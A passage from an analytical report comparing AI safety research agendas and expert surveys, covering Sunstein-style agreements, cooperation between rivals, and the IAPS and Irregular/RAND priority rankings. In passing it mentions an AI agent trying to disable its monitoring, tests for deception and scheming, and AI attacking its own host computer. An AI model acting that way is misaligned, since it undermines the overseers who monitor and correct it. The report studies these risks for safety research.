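People can agree on a principle without agreeing on how it applies. Most people agree that murder is wrong, for example, but they disagree about whether abortion is murder. Legislators can create a regulatory agency by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave officials to decide what those words require. Sunstein counts these as incompletely theorised agreements too, but he is mainly interested in the reverse case, in which people settle a particular dispute without agreeing on a principle.

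An item on a research agenda, such as "develop better evaluations", is more specific than "make AI safe" but much less specific than a grant to a named laboratory for a particular experiment. Two people who endorse better evaluations may have different experiments in mind, just as two legislators may have different ideas of what is reasonable. Sunstein's case for these agreements rests largely on a court's need to reach a decision. Agreeing on a list of topics settles less, so it brings only part of the benefit.

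According to Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. A group drafting a research agenda may be tempted to do the opposite. If members object to a specific topic, the easiest fix is broader wording that everyone can accept, but a funder learns less from it.

Sunstein lists seven advantages of these agreements for courts, and some also apply to research. Judges who rule on narrow grounds do not reject the loser's whole outlook, so the loser can accept the decision and hope to win another case. Scientists whose topic a funder ranks low can likewise keep their view of the risks and apply again. Narrow agreements also leave room for new facts and suit people who don't have time to work out a complete theory.

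Other advantages apply only to courts. Judges have to respect precedents set by people with many different outlooks, which makes a single consistent theory hard to apply. They also lack the authority of elected politicians, which gives them a reason to avoid sweeping theories. Scientists have no such reason to avoid the question of how dangerous AI systems are, and answering it is part of their work.

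Sunstein also accepts that people may properly challenge one another's deepest commitments when these rest on demonstrable errors of fact. This matters more for AI than for sentencing, because an uplift study can provide some evidence on whether a chatbot helps novices plan a biological attack, while no experiment can establish whether punishment should give offenders what they deserve. The case for leaving a disagreement alone is weaker when a study could narrow it.

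### Near-term and long-term concerns about AI

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a divide among people who worked on AI policy. Some concentrated on existing problems, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition. Others worried more about future systems that might match or exceed people at most tasks. Stix and Maas thought the divide was blurrier than it seemed, because the real disagreements did not sort people neatly into two camps. They still expected the divide to do damage. Governments might see the two groups as competing lobbies, and other people with narrower aims might shape AI policy first.

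One of these disagreements is about what counts as evidence. When a present-day system does something its developers did not intend, some researchers see an early, small-scale case of a much larger danger, while others think it reveals little about future systems. Researchers also disagree about the practical question of whether anyone can usefully prepare now for technology that may be very different. Stix and Maas think people exaggerate this conflict. Surveillance and job automation are likely to become more disruptive as systems improve, and a society already in turmoil would be less able to deal with a more dangerous system later.

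The labels have become dated since 2021. For example, AI-assisted biological attacks are hardly a long-term concern if the second edition of the Singapore Consensus is right about how soon one may be possible. But the Delphi panel's dispute over whether AI systems have goals of their own showed that the disagreement over evidence remains.

Stix and Maas set two conditions for using an incompletely theorised agreement. First, the underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. If a few more months of discussion would settle it, it would be better to keep talking. Second, both groups must want to solve the same urgent practical problem, since they could wait if nothing were urgent.

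They propose four policy areas in which both conditions might hold:

- Rules on publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some supporters would be thinking of criminals who exploit new language models, and others of the eventual release of far more advanced systems.
- Limits on military uses of AI, where people from both groups had already worked together for years.
- Protection against AI-generated disinformation, since a society that can't establish basic facts will handle any AI problem badly.
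- Limits on technology that secretly steers what people see and do.

The last of these brings together people whose concerns are especially far apart. Someone worried about present harms may object to companies profiting from personal data, while someone concerned with the coming centuries may fear "value lock-in", in which one group uses technology to keep its own values in force indefinitely. Both could support a law requiring companies and governments to disclose how they use such tools.

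Stix and Maas also suggest joint research on how to influence AI companies, such as whether a company fixes a biased product after somebody publicly names it, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do at work. These are questions for social science. The Singapore Consensus leaves policy out, so we can't tell from the names on it whether the policy alliance that Stix and Maas wanted would work.

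### Can such an agreement last?

Stix and Maas raise the most serious objection to their own proposal, that these agreements may be brittle. People who haven't discussed their reasons for supporting a project don't know at what point they would stop supporting it. For example, two groups may both support incident reporting, a shared record of AI failures, until someone has to define an incident. A group concerned with discrimination may want to include every case in which a system treated someone unfairly, even minor ones. A group concerned with loss of control may care more about an agent that tried to disable its monitoring and failed, even though nobody was harmed. A reporting office with a small staff can't investigate everything, so the groups discover that they want it to investigate different cases.

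An early agreement may also end a debate that would have led to a better policy. Stix and Maas describe two groups who settle on policy X because they assume their disagreement will never end. If they had kept talking, both might have come to prefer policy Y. The loss would be hard to notice because nobody would know what further discussion would have led to.

They reply that an incompletely theorised agreement is a stopgap, useful while a problem is urgent, and that people should return to the deeper questions over time. They also warn against agreeing on vague principles. A statement that developers should build AI responsibly commits nobody to anything, while a certification scheme with named safety tests at least gives companies specific steps to take. They think a vague agreement would be the worst outcome, because it discourages argument about principles without producing any action.

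The advice to be specific is sound, but it addresses vagueness better than brittleness. Groups that have agreed on three safety tests can still split over whether to require a fourth. Specific wording may even make them split sooner, which is useful if it happens before anyone has spent much money. The reply about lost debate depends on AI policy being urgent and the disagreement being intractable. Stix and Maas admit that both are assumptions others may not accept.

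Agreements on research have an advantage over agreements on policy because a study can change the beliefs that divided its supporters, whereas a ban on some use of AI may produce little information about whether it was necessary. This makes agreeing on research easier to defend as a stopgap, provided that someone uses the results to revisit the original dispute. There is also little sign so far that the Singapore Consensus has stopped people from arguing about risk, since the Delphi panel did so at length a few months later. However, few studies can test claims about systems that do not exist yet, so some of the disagreement will outlast even a well-designed research programme.

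### The argument from mutual interest

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, so they had the same reason to want the devices and did not need different theories that happened to support the same project. The obstacle was the danger of helping an enemy, but the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

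Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this case and others to explain why rivals work together. Some dangers cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. A country may share a safety technique because it is safer if its rival uses the technique too. Rivals may also want to avoid misreading each other. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. Some projects also cost too much for a single country. Bucknall and colleagues mention the ITER fusion reactor, which also illustrates the difficulties, since it is nine years behind schedule.

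They count two kinds of activity as cooperation. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared goals but pursue them separately. In collaboration, they work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Contributing to a research agenda is mostly coordination, and it is much less dangerous for a country than letting foreign researchers examine its models. A long list of international signatures is therefore only modest evidence that countries would accept joint work.

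American and Chinese scientists already publish more joint research than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers, although most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author. Cooperation between the two governments was much more limited when Bucknall and colleagues wrote their paper. The main example they give is a November 2024 agreement to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

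Bucknall and colleagues judge possible areas of joint research by four dangers:

1. The work could make AI systems more capable everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them better behaved and also more useful.
2. It could help a rival catch up with, or overtake, the country that shares it.
3. It could reveal secrets about something other than AI. A study of how AI might attack a country's power grid may require detailed knowledge of the grid.
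4. It could give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

They apply these criteria to four areas of research. The table gives their main reasons for and against sharing each one.

| Area | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems and hardware | The parties can limit checks to claims that all of them already know about | Inspectors could learn how a data centre protects itself, or a partner could build in a way to cheat |
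| Protocols: written standards and good practice | They mostly record knowledge that everyone already has | A country could shape the standards to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | General testing software need not reveal national secrets | A partner could use the computing power to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Tests for bias or false statements require no military knowledge | Ways of drawing out a model's full abilities could help a rival improve its own model |

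Bucknall and colleagues conclude that countries can cooperate on verification and protocols more easily than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise countries to avoid the other two. Cooperating on verification is easier because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. If a government declares how much computing power it used to train a model, the other side needs only enough access to check that figure. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limits what observers can learn by allowing only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance.

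The danger from evaluations is less obvious, since a test does not make a model more capable. But testers look for ways to improve a model's performance so that they can find out the most it can do. Researchers discovered that telling a language model to think step by step produced much better answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A team that shares such a technique to improve a safety test also shares a way to build a stronger system. A good measure of a dangerous ability can also help a developer who wants a model to have that ability.

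Scientists with different concerns can easily agree on evaluations, which are useful for studying many hazards. But rival governments have reason to keep some evaluations to themselves, mostly those about cyberattacks and weapons. Tests for bias and false information are easier to share. A programme limited to research that governments are willing to share may therefore give less attention to weapons, however dangerous its participants believe they are.

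The Singapore Consensus uses "areas of mutual interest" for research that rivals can share with little downside, but a government also needs to know the benefits of sharing. Bucknall and colleagues say they do not estimate the benefits of each area. A protocol that repeats what everyone knows may be safe to share partly because it adds so little. The analysis also relies on the authors' judgement, and they did not score the areas or test whether officials in rival countries would agree. None of the 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation, so Chinese officials might well identify other dangers. Two of the authors, Bengio and Mindermann, also helped to produce the Singapore Consensus, which makes the similar reasoning in the two documents less surprising.

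### A worked example

An invented example shows how agreement on a list differs from agreement on spending. Two experts each estimate the harm that AI will cause through discrimination, biological misuse and loss of control. Both expect 100 units of harm in total. Expert 1 expects 60 units from discrimination, 30 from biological misuse and 10 from loss of control. Expert 2 expects 10, 30 and 60 units, in the same order.

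A funder offers the experts four research projects that cost the same. A project's value to an expert is the sum of each harm multiplied by the share of it that the project would prevent. Fairness auditing, for instance, would prevent a quarter of the harm from discrimination, which is 15 units for Expert 1 and 2.5 for Expert 2.

| Project | Effect | Harm prevented, Expert 1 | Harm prevented, Expert 2 |
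|---|---|---|---|
| Better evaluation | Cuts every harm by 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Incident reporting | Cuts every harm by 8% | 8 | 8 |
| Fairness auditing | Cuts discrimination by 25% | 15 | 2.5 |
| Oversight of agents | Cuts loss of control by 25% | 2.5 | 15 |

Both experts estimate that every project would prevent at least 2.5 units of harm, so both would approve the whole list. If there were money for only one project, Expert 1 would choose fairness auditing and Expert 2 would choose oversight of agents, and each values the other's choice at a sixth of their own. Both rank better evaluation second, so it is an obvious compromise.

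If there is money for two projects, funding evaluation and incident reporting is worth 18 to each expert, while funding fairness auditing and oversight of agents is worth 17.5 to each. The two general projects are therefore the better choice, by half a unit, if the experts want a pair that serves them equally well. An expert choosing alone would combine evaluation with their own specialist project, which would be worth 25 to them and 12.5 to the other expert.

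The value of the general projects doesn't depend on the dispute, because they reduce every harm by the same percentage. Ten per cent of 100 is 10, however an expert divides the 100 among the hazards. The experts could disagree even more sharply about discrimination and loss of control, and evaluation would still be worth the same to both. This gives them a reason to rank evaluation fairly high, which is a stronger basis for agreement than merely approving of a list.

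Both experts like the two general projects equally, but that pair may not be the funder's best choice. If the funder has no idea which expert is right and averages their estimates, fairness auditing and oversight of agents are worth 8.75 each, slightly more than incident reporting at 8. The best pair is then evaluation plus either specialist project, worth 18.75 in total. That pair prevents more harm on average than the two general projects, but one expert will think that the funder has backed the wrong hazard.

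The general pair's half-unit lead also depends on adding the effects together. If evaluation removes 10% of a harm first, incident reporting can remove only 8% of what is left. The general pair would then prevent 17.2 units instead of 18, while the specialist pair would still prevent 17.5, because auditing and oversight act on different harms. The specialist pair would also lead if incident reporting cut every harm by 7% instead of 8%, and nobody can measure the effects of real research that precisely.

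Whether the experts approve the full list depends on what the projects cost. In the example, an expert approves any project that prevents some harm. If each project had to prevent at least 5 units of harm to be worth its cost, Expert 1 would reject oversight of agents and Expert 2 would reject fairness auditing. Only the general projects would still have both experts' support.

Calling evaluation a general project also makes the large assumption that the same work helps with every risk. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen does little to reveal bias in hiring software, so an evaluation programme would have to choose which risks to test for. Suppose it cut loss of control by 20% and the other two harms by only 5%. It would then be worth 6.5 to Expert 1 and 14 to Expert 2, and their disagreement about risks would become a disagreement about what the programme should test.

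The two experts also agree on how well every project would work, but real experts may not. Someone who thinks AI systems will never pursue goals of their own may expect very little from research on agents that resist control, even before considering the size of the harm. Surveys that ask experts to rate research areas separately can reveal some of these differences.

Finally, every project in the example reduces harm. Bucknall and colleagues' concern about capabilities gives us reason to doubt that this is always true. If better evaluation also helped companies build more dangerous systems, an expert who feared those systems might give it a value below zero. That expert would want evaluation off the list, and adding more topics would not win back their support.

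## Do experts still agree when they rate research areas one by one?

The contributors to the Singapore Consensus never rated its topics. The closest substitutes are two studies in which other experts scored research areas or projects one by one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) surveyed 53 researchers about technical safety work. Irregular, a security company, and RAND, a research organisation, asked a smaller group about AI security. Experts in the IAPS survey agreed fairly well that testing models for hidden abilities and monitoring AI agents are worthwhile. The exact ranks in both studies are much less reliable, because one changed answer could move the top item to sixth or seventh place.

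### Support for more safety research in general

A much larger survey by AI Impacts asked the easier question of whether AI researchers want more safety research. The group has run the survey four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. It invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 responses. According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research.

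They agreed much less about policy. When AI Impacts asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

Portfolio does not break down support for safety research by how dangerous respondents think AI is, but its other figures set a lower limit on support among the less worried. About 49% of respondents put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly lasting loss of human power, below 10%. Only 28% did not ask for more safety research. Even if all of that 28% were in the less worried group, at least two-fifths of the group would still have wanted more research, assuming that similar people answered both questions. So support for safety research extends well beyond people who expect a catastrophe.

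But they may not all want the same research. Of the respondents, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

### How IAPS ranked research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical safety research into 105 areas, grouped in 20 categories. They based the list largely on a 2024 review of open problems with language models, and revised it after talking to about 15 specialists. They then invited 515 researchers, mainly lead authors of papers used as examples of each area. About one in ten (53 people) took part, between December 2024 and March 2025.

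Each respondent chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. They stated how far they agreed with two claims about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

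O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get what they call a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area under fairness and privacy. That left 76 areas, and these ten came first:

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
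| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that earlier tests missed | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
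| 7 | Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Most of the top ten research areas involve measuring AI systems' capabilities or monitoring their behavior. Mathematical theories of how neural networks learn came last, with a score of 4.67. Formal verification, one of the topics in the Singapore Consensus, came 54th.

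The score depends heavily on how much money a funder has. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model's parameters, tied for third on importance with 4.75 but ranked 44th overall, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government with $500 million to spend might rank it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, multi-year programmes for such security work.

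Multiplying the ratings can also be misleading because they are based on different amounts of progress. Experts rate importance on the assumption that researchers completely solve the area's main problems, but they rate tractability by whether researchers would make significant progress. An area where early progress is easy but a full solution is far off can therefore score well on both, even if the progress that $10 million buys would prevent little harm. The ratings also measure agreement with a statement, so an area rated 4 for importance does not necessarily prevent twice as much harm as one rated 2.

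One respondent objected that the top-ranked area, predicting new abilities, could help developers build more powerful systems, which might cancel out the safety benefit. The importance scale has no option for research that increases risk, so someone who thought the work harmful could only choose "strongly disagree", the same answer as someone who thought it useless.

### How much the ranking depends on a few people

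Three people rated the importance of predicting emerging abilities, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead, its score would have dropped from 21.25 to 18.42, and it would have ranked sixth. Sixteen people rated the search for abilities that earlier tests missed, so the same change by one of them would have lowered that area's score by only about half a point.

Only one of the top five areas, agent monitoring, had more than four raters, and the bottom three had three each. Small groups produce extreme averages more often than large ones, even when the areas they rate are equally good, so some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right.

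Rankings are more reliable for areas that many experts rated. Five areas of research on evaluating models had at least 14 ratings on each question, and they ranked 6th, 14th, 22nd, 24th and 25th, all in the top third. Some of the most reliable support in the survey is therefore for better evaluation methods, rather than for the tests of particular dangers that ranked highest.

People also rated areas in their own field, which could inflate the scores. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. But specialists didn't always rate their own field highly. The three people who rated the theory of how training algorithms search for good solutions had chosen that category as a match for their expertise, yet they gave it 2.00 for importance.

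A bigger difficulty is that different people rated different categories. Evaluation specialists might give a 4 to work that security engineers would give a 3, and the survey has no way to correct for this. The Delphi panel's severity ratings had a similar weakness, though each item had far more raters.

### Which areas divided the experts

Averages hide disagreement, so O'Brien and colleagues also calculated the variance of the ratings, which measures how far individual answers lie from the average. Variance is zero if everyone gives the same answer, and about 4 if a group splits evenly between 1 and 5. These are the areas with the lowest and highest variance:

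| Research area | Raters | Variance, importance | Variance, tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lowest variance* | | | |
| Finding abilities that earlier tests missed | 16 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Security of systems with several agents | 6–7 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14–15 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
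| *Highest variance* | | | |
| AI architectures that allow proofs of safety | 12 | 2.63 | 2.97 |
| Tracing features and circuits inside models | 6–7 | 2.95 | 2.17 |
| Data-centre security | 7 | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 5 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| Tamper-proof hardware | 7 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The 12 raters were split on the importance of architectures that allow proofs of safety. The average rating of 3.92 and the variance are possible only if seven or eight raters strongly agreed that the area was important, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral. A funder who saw only the average would see moderate support instead of this split.

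Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, appears in both halves of the table. Seven or eight people rated each of the two areas, probably mostly the same people, because respondents rated areas within a category they had chosen. They agreed that researchers should check whether interpretability methods work, but disagreed sharply about the value of one of the main methods. These views are compatible because sceptics and enthusiasts can both want a method to be tested fairly.

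O'Brien and colleagues find the same pattern more widely. Respondents tended to agree in their ratings of research on evaluating and detecting problems, and to disagree about research on safeguards against them. This fits the worked example in the previous section, in which two experts with opposite views of the risks valued better evaluation equally. But it supports that explanation only indirectly, because O'Brien and colleagues did not ask respondents which risks worried them most. All five low-variance areas also had high average ratings, which leave less room for answers to differ.

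In its web summary of the *Expert Survey*, IAPS recommends funding tests of dangerous capabilities, scalable oversight tools, and the measurement and monitoring of groups of agents, and says these areas have "strong expert consensus". The evidence for this is uneven. Only three or four experts rated each of the tests for weapons, deception and hacking, and none of these tests appears among the areas with the lowest variance. The highest-ranked area in the survey's scalable oversight category, which covers ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check, came only 32nd. IAPS may have meant the monitoring of agents, which had a high score and low variance.

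### Fifty-two of 53 found something worth funding

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues interpret this as broad optimism about what funders could achieve. The result counts against the view that AI safety is too vague or too difficult for money to help.

It is weak evidence of agreement, however, because the respondents did not have to pick the same area, and they rated about ten areas each on average. Suppose that everyone rated exactly ten areas at random, with a one-in-three chance of giving each area a 4 or more on both questions. About 52 of 53 people would then rate at least one area that highly. The respondents had also mostly built careers in the areas they were rating, and few people choose a research field that they consider both unimportant and hopeless.

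### Which harms counted as severe

The importance question defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a definition that experts from different backgrounds could apply in the same way. Without one, one respondent might have thought of a stock-market crash and another of the end of humanity. They compare their definition to the numerical safety goals that nuclear regulators use.

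But the definition also settles part of the dispute about risks before anyone answers. Hiring software could unfairly reject hundreds of thousands of applicants without killing anyone or causing $10 billion in lost wages. The same applies to sexual deepfakes, or to an automated system that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud. A respondent who considered these the worst harms from AI would have had to rate research on them low in importance or ignore the wording of the question.

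The threshold also covers disasters of very different sizes. An accident that kills 150 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million are both "severe", so a respondent could give the same rating to research that would help prevent either. Someone mainly concerned about human extinction might object to the definition too. A higher threshold would have favoured research on the largest catastrophes, and a lower one would have favoured research on everyday harms.

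Leaving severe harm undefined wouldn't let a survey avoid this choice, because each respondent would then use their own definition. A survey could ask the same people to rate each area under two or three definitions and report how much the order changed. O'Brien and colleagues used only one definition, so their ranking shows which areas experts favour when they accept a particular view of which harms matter.

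### Irregular's agenda for AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the narrower subject of AI security. This includes protecting models from theft, stopping attackers from misusing them, and containing AI agents that might attack the computers they run on. Most of the senior authors work at Irregular or RAND, and others come from companies and research groups such as Palo Alto Networks and Redwood Research.

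The researchers interviewed five experts to draw up a starting list of about 60 projects, then held a workshop with 14 people: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants suggested more projects, and the organisers merged duplicates, leaving 68. Each participant rated the projects for importance from 1 to 5 before discussing them in small groups. Seven other experts later estimated how much effort each project would take, including the difficulty of getting organisations to work together. The researchers also searched public sources for existing work on each project.

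To match the wording of their scoring guide, they converted the importance ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Unlike the IAPS survey, this scale allows for projects that experts consider harmful. It also gives a lot of weight to enthusiastic minorities. A project that two experts rate 5 and eight rate 2 averages 20, while a project that all ten rate 4 averages only 10.

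The project ranked highest for importance was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI systems, which scored 46.89. A panel of 14 can produce that score only if nine people rated the project and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, the project would have ranked seventh. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgements.

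To estimate cost-effectiveness, they used this formula:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

Adding one accounts for the new project. If three teams already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of its importance. This rewards neglected projects but assumes that every team contributes equally.

The two rankings, before Gekker and colleagues merged some similar projects, were very different:

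| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | Public hub of security resources | 2.29 |
| 2 | Government intelligence for AI companies | 46.75 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 1.74 |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | 46.00 | Specifications for expert test attacks | 1.27 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Advice on responding to incidents | 1.00 |
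| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | Risk management for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | Studying how AI could attack its own host | 0.65 |
| 7 | Better ways to share information | 37.89 | Protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 |
| 8 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
| 9 | Tamper-proof storage for model parameters | 35.54 | Linking AI abilities to effects on society | 0.53 |
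| 10 | Provable limits on what AI can do | 35.20 | Shared vocabulary | 0.51 |

Only the auditing protocols appear in both columns. Gekker and colleagues count a second project, risk management for AI agents, but it ranked eleventh for importance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the cost-effective projects are mostly shared tools the field lacks, while the important ones tend to need government action or difficult technical research.

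Effort and existing work affected the second ranking far more than importance did. The experts rated confidential computing, which protects data and models while a computer is using them, almost five times as important as the resource hub. But its cost-effectiveness score was 0.02, less than a hundredth of the hub's.

Gekker and colleagues give detailed scores for only 20 of the 68 projects, and chose nearly all of those for ranking in the top ten on one measure or the other. Projects that scored moderately well on both may be missing, so the small overlap does not show that important security work is usually expensive.

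Irregular also has a financial interest in the results. It sells test attacks, model evaluations and security audits to AI companies and governments. According to the agenda's disclosure statement, several recommendations, including the auditing protocols and the specifications for test attacks, match these services and could expand the market for them. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop, and two of the authors founded the company and own shares in it.

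RAND had independent reviewers, who knew about these interests, check whether the method favoured them. The workshop participants gave the importance scores, which also limits the company's influence. But the company helped prepare the list they scored, and a project's wording can affect how important it sounds. Since the only project in both top tens is one that Irregular sells, it would be worth having another organisation repeat the exercise.

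### Does the agreement survive being put in order?

The IAPS survey can't show whether most respondents would rank roughly the same areas highest, because two people who chose different categories may not have rated any of the same areas. Gekker and colleagues gave all their workshop participants the same list, so they could have compared individual rankings, but they published only averages and measures of spread.

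The averages suggest a rough order. Respondents in the IAPS survey rated evaluation and the monitoring of agents well above the theory of deep learning, and a funder could reasonably act on that gap. The order among the top ten is too uncertain to use, because most of their scores are within two points of each other and several come from only three or four respondents.

Agreement between the two studies adds some support for particular judgements. For example, both panels considered confidential computing important. In the IAPS survey it averaged 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, and in Irregular's workshop it came fourth for importance but did very badly on cost-effectiveness. Both groups seem to have seen it as valuable work that a small grant would not finish. The two studies are not completely independent, because Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised O'Brien and colleagues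 and helped write the security agenda.

The results for AI agents are harder to reconcile. IAPS's respondents thought $10 million would bring clear progress on monitoring agents, and rated the tractability of this work at 4.22. Irregular's participants ranked permission rules for agents third for importance, but the project scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. Some of the difference comes from the questions, since O'Brien and colleagues asked about progress from an extra grant and Gekker and colleagues asked about the effort of a whole project. Monitoring an agent is also easier than getting many organisations to adopt the same rules for what it may do. Even so, the two studies would give a funder very different ideas of whether a modest grant for work on agents is worthwhile.

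The results also depend on which areas experts are asked to rate. O'Brien and colleagues left out policy, but Irregular included it, and its participants put a government strategy first. That strategy protects American AI companies from other countries, so a panel of Chinese experts would be unlikely to choose it.

Neither study tested whether experts agree on a budget. In the IAPS ranking, 40 of the 76 areas averaged 4 or more for importance. Giving each the $10 million mentioned in the tractability question would cost $400 million. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask anyone which areas to cut if only $100 million were available.

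## Which disciplines and which kinds of research are left out?

The Singapore Consensus and the IAPS survey mostly record the views of computer scientists and AI policy specialists. Both exclude research on policy. The survey also excludes most sociotechnical research, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that build, use or are affected by them. Lawyers, sociologists and philosophers might well support many of the priorities on these lists, but nobody seems to have asked a group of them to write their own list and compared the results.

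### Who took part

The table below sorts contributors to both editions of the Singapore Consensus by type of institution, using the published lists of names. Neither edition does this itself. Each person counts once, under the first affiliation given. Public research institutes count with universities, and government safety institutes and bodies such as the OECD count as government. The 2026 figures leave out the secretariat.

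| Type of institution | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research institutes | 46 (41%) | 36 (31%) |
| Non-profit organisations | 27 (24%) | 37 (32%) |
| Governments and international bodies | 21 (19%) | 15 (13%) |
| Companies | 19 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
| Not classified | 0 | 7 (6%) |
| Total | 113 | 115 |

Some of the shift from universities to non-profits comes from how people listed their affiliations. Max Tegmark appears under MIT in 2025 and under the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, in 2026. James Petrie listed Oxford and the same institute in both years but reversed the order. A different rule for classifying borderline organisations would change the category of a few more people.

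Disciplines are harder to establish because the lists give universities but not departments. Social science is represented by Lan Xue, who sat on the committee both times and studies public policy, and Robert Trager, a 2025 contributor and political scientist. But many of the non-profits, such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Palisade Research, focus on AI safety, so they add little disciplinary variety. The 2026 list is somewhat broader because it includes the UN Development Programme and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian group that studies technology and society.

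Neither list appears to include a trade union, a consumer association or a patients' organisation. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society similarly described community advocacy groups as a notable omission from much work on AI safety in a workshop report, and acknowledged that nobody has settled what their role should be.

Of the 53 respondents to the IAPS survey, 43 answered questions about their background. Of these, about 36 (84%) gave machine learning, computer science or engineering as their main field, and about three (7%) gave public policy or governance. Only one worked mainly for a government. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that having so many machine-learning academics may have skewed the results towards topics popular in that field and away from privacy and fairness. The skew probably began with the invitations, because they chose whom to invite largely based on their list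 of technical topics.

### What a technical scope removes

Suppose a city wants a general-purpose model to decide which families its social workers visit first. A computer scientist can measure how often the model misses a child in danger. A sociologist would ask where the case records came from, since families who rely on public services leave more records than families who can pay for private help. A lawyer would ask how a parent could challenge a visit and who would be liable for a mistake. An ethicist might ask whether the city should build the system at all. The Singapore Consensus can accommodate the measurements and some of the sociologist's concerns, but the lawyer's and ethicist's questions are mainly about policy.

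Theוclosest concept in the 2025 text to the ethicist's question is "validation", which means checking that a system meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Song and colleagues summarize this as asking whether the engineers built the right system. Validation usually happens after someone has decided to build a system. The definition also lists the developer's needs alongside society's without explaining what to do when they conflict.

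The question of who bears the harm can be left out in a similar way. An AI system that costs a million people $10 each causes the same total loss, $10 million, as one that costs a thousand people $10,000 each, but a lawyer or an economist who studies inequality would treat the two cases very differently. Song and colleagues do list inequality as a subject for field tests. They can include research that measures it, but not research that decides how much inequality to accept.

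They also describe disagreement over how AI systems should behave as fundamentally unsolvable, and suggest managing it with voting and social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a group decision. This is a sensible use of another discipline, but somebody first has to decide who may vote and what the options are. For example, a company could let users vote on how a companion chatbot talks to teenagers without asking whether it should sell the chatbot to teenagers.

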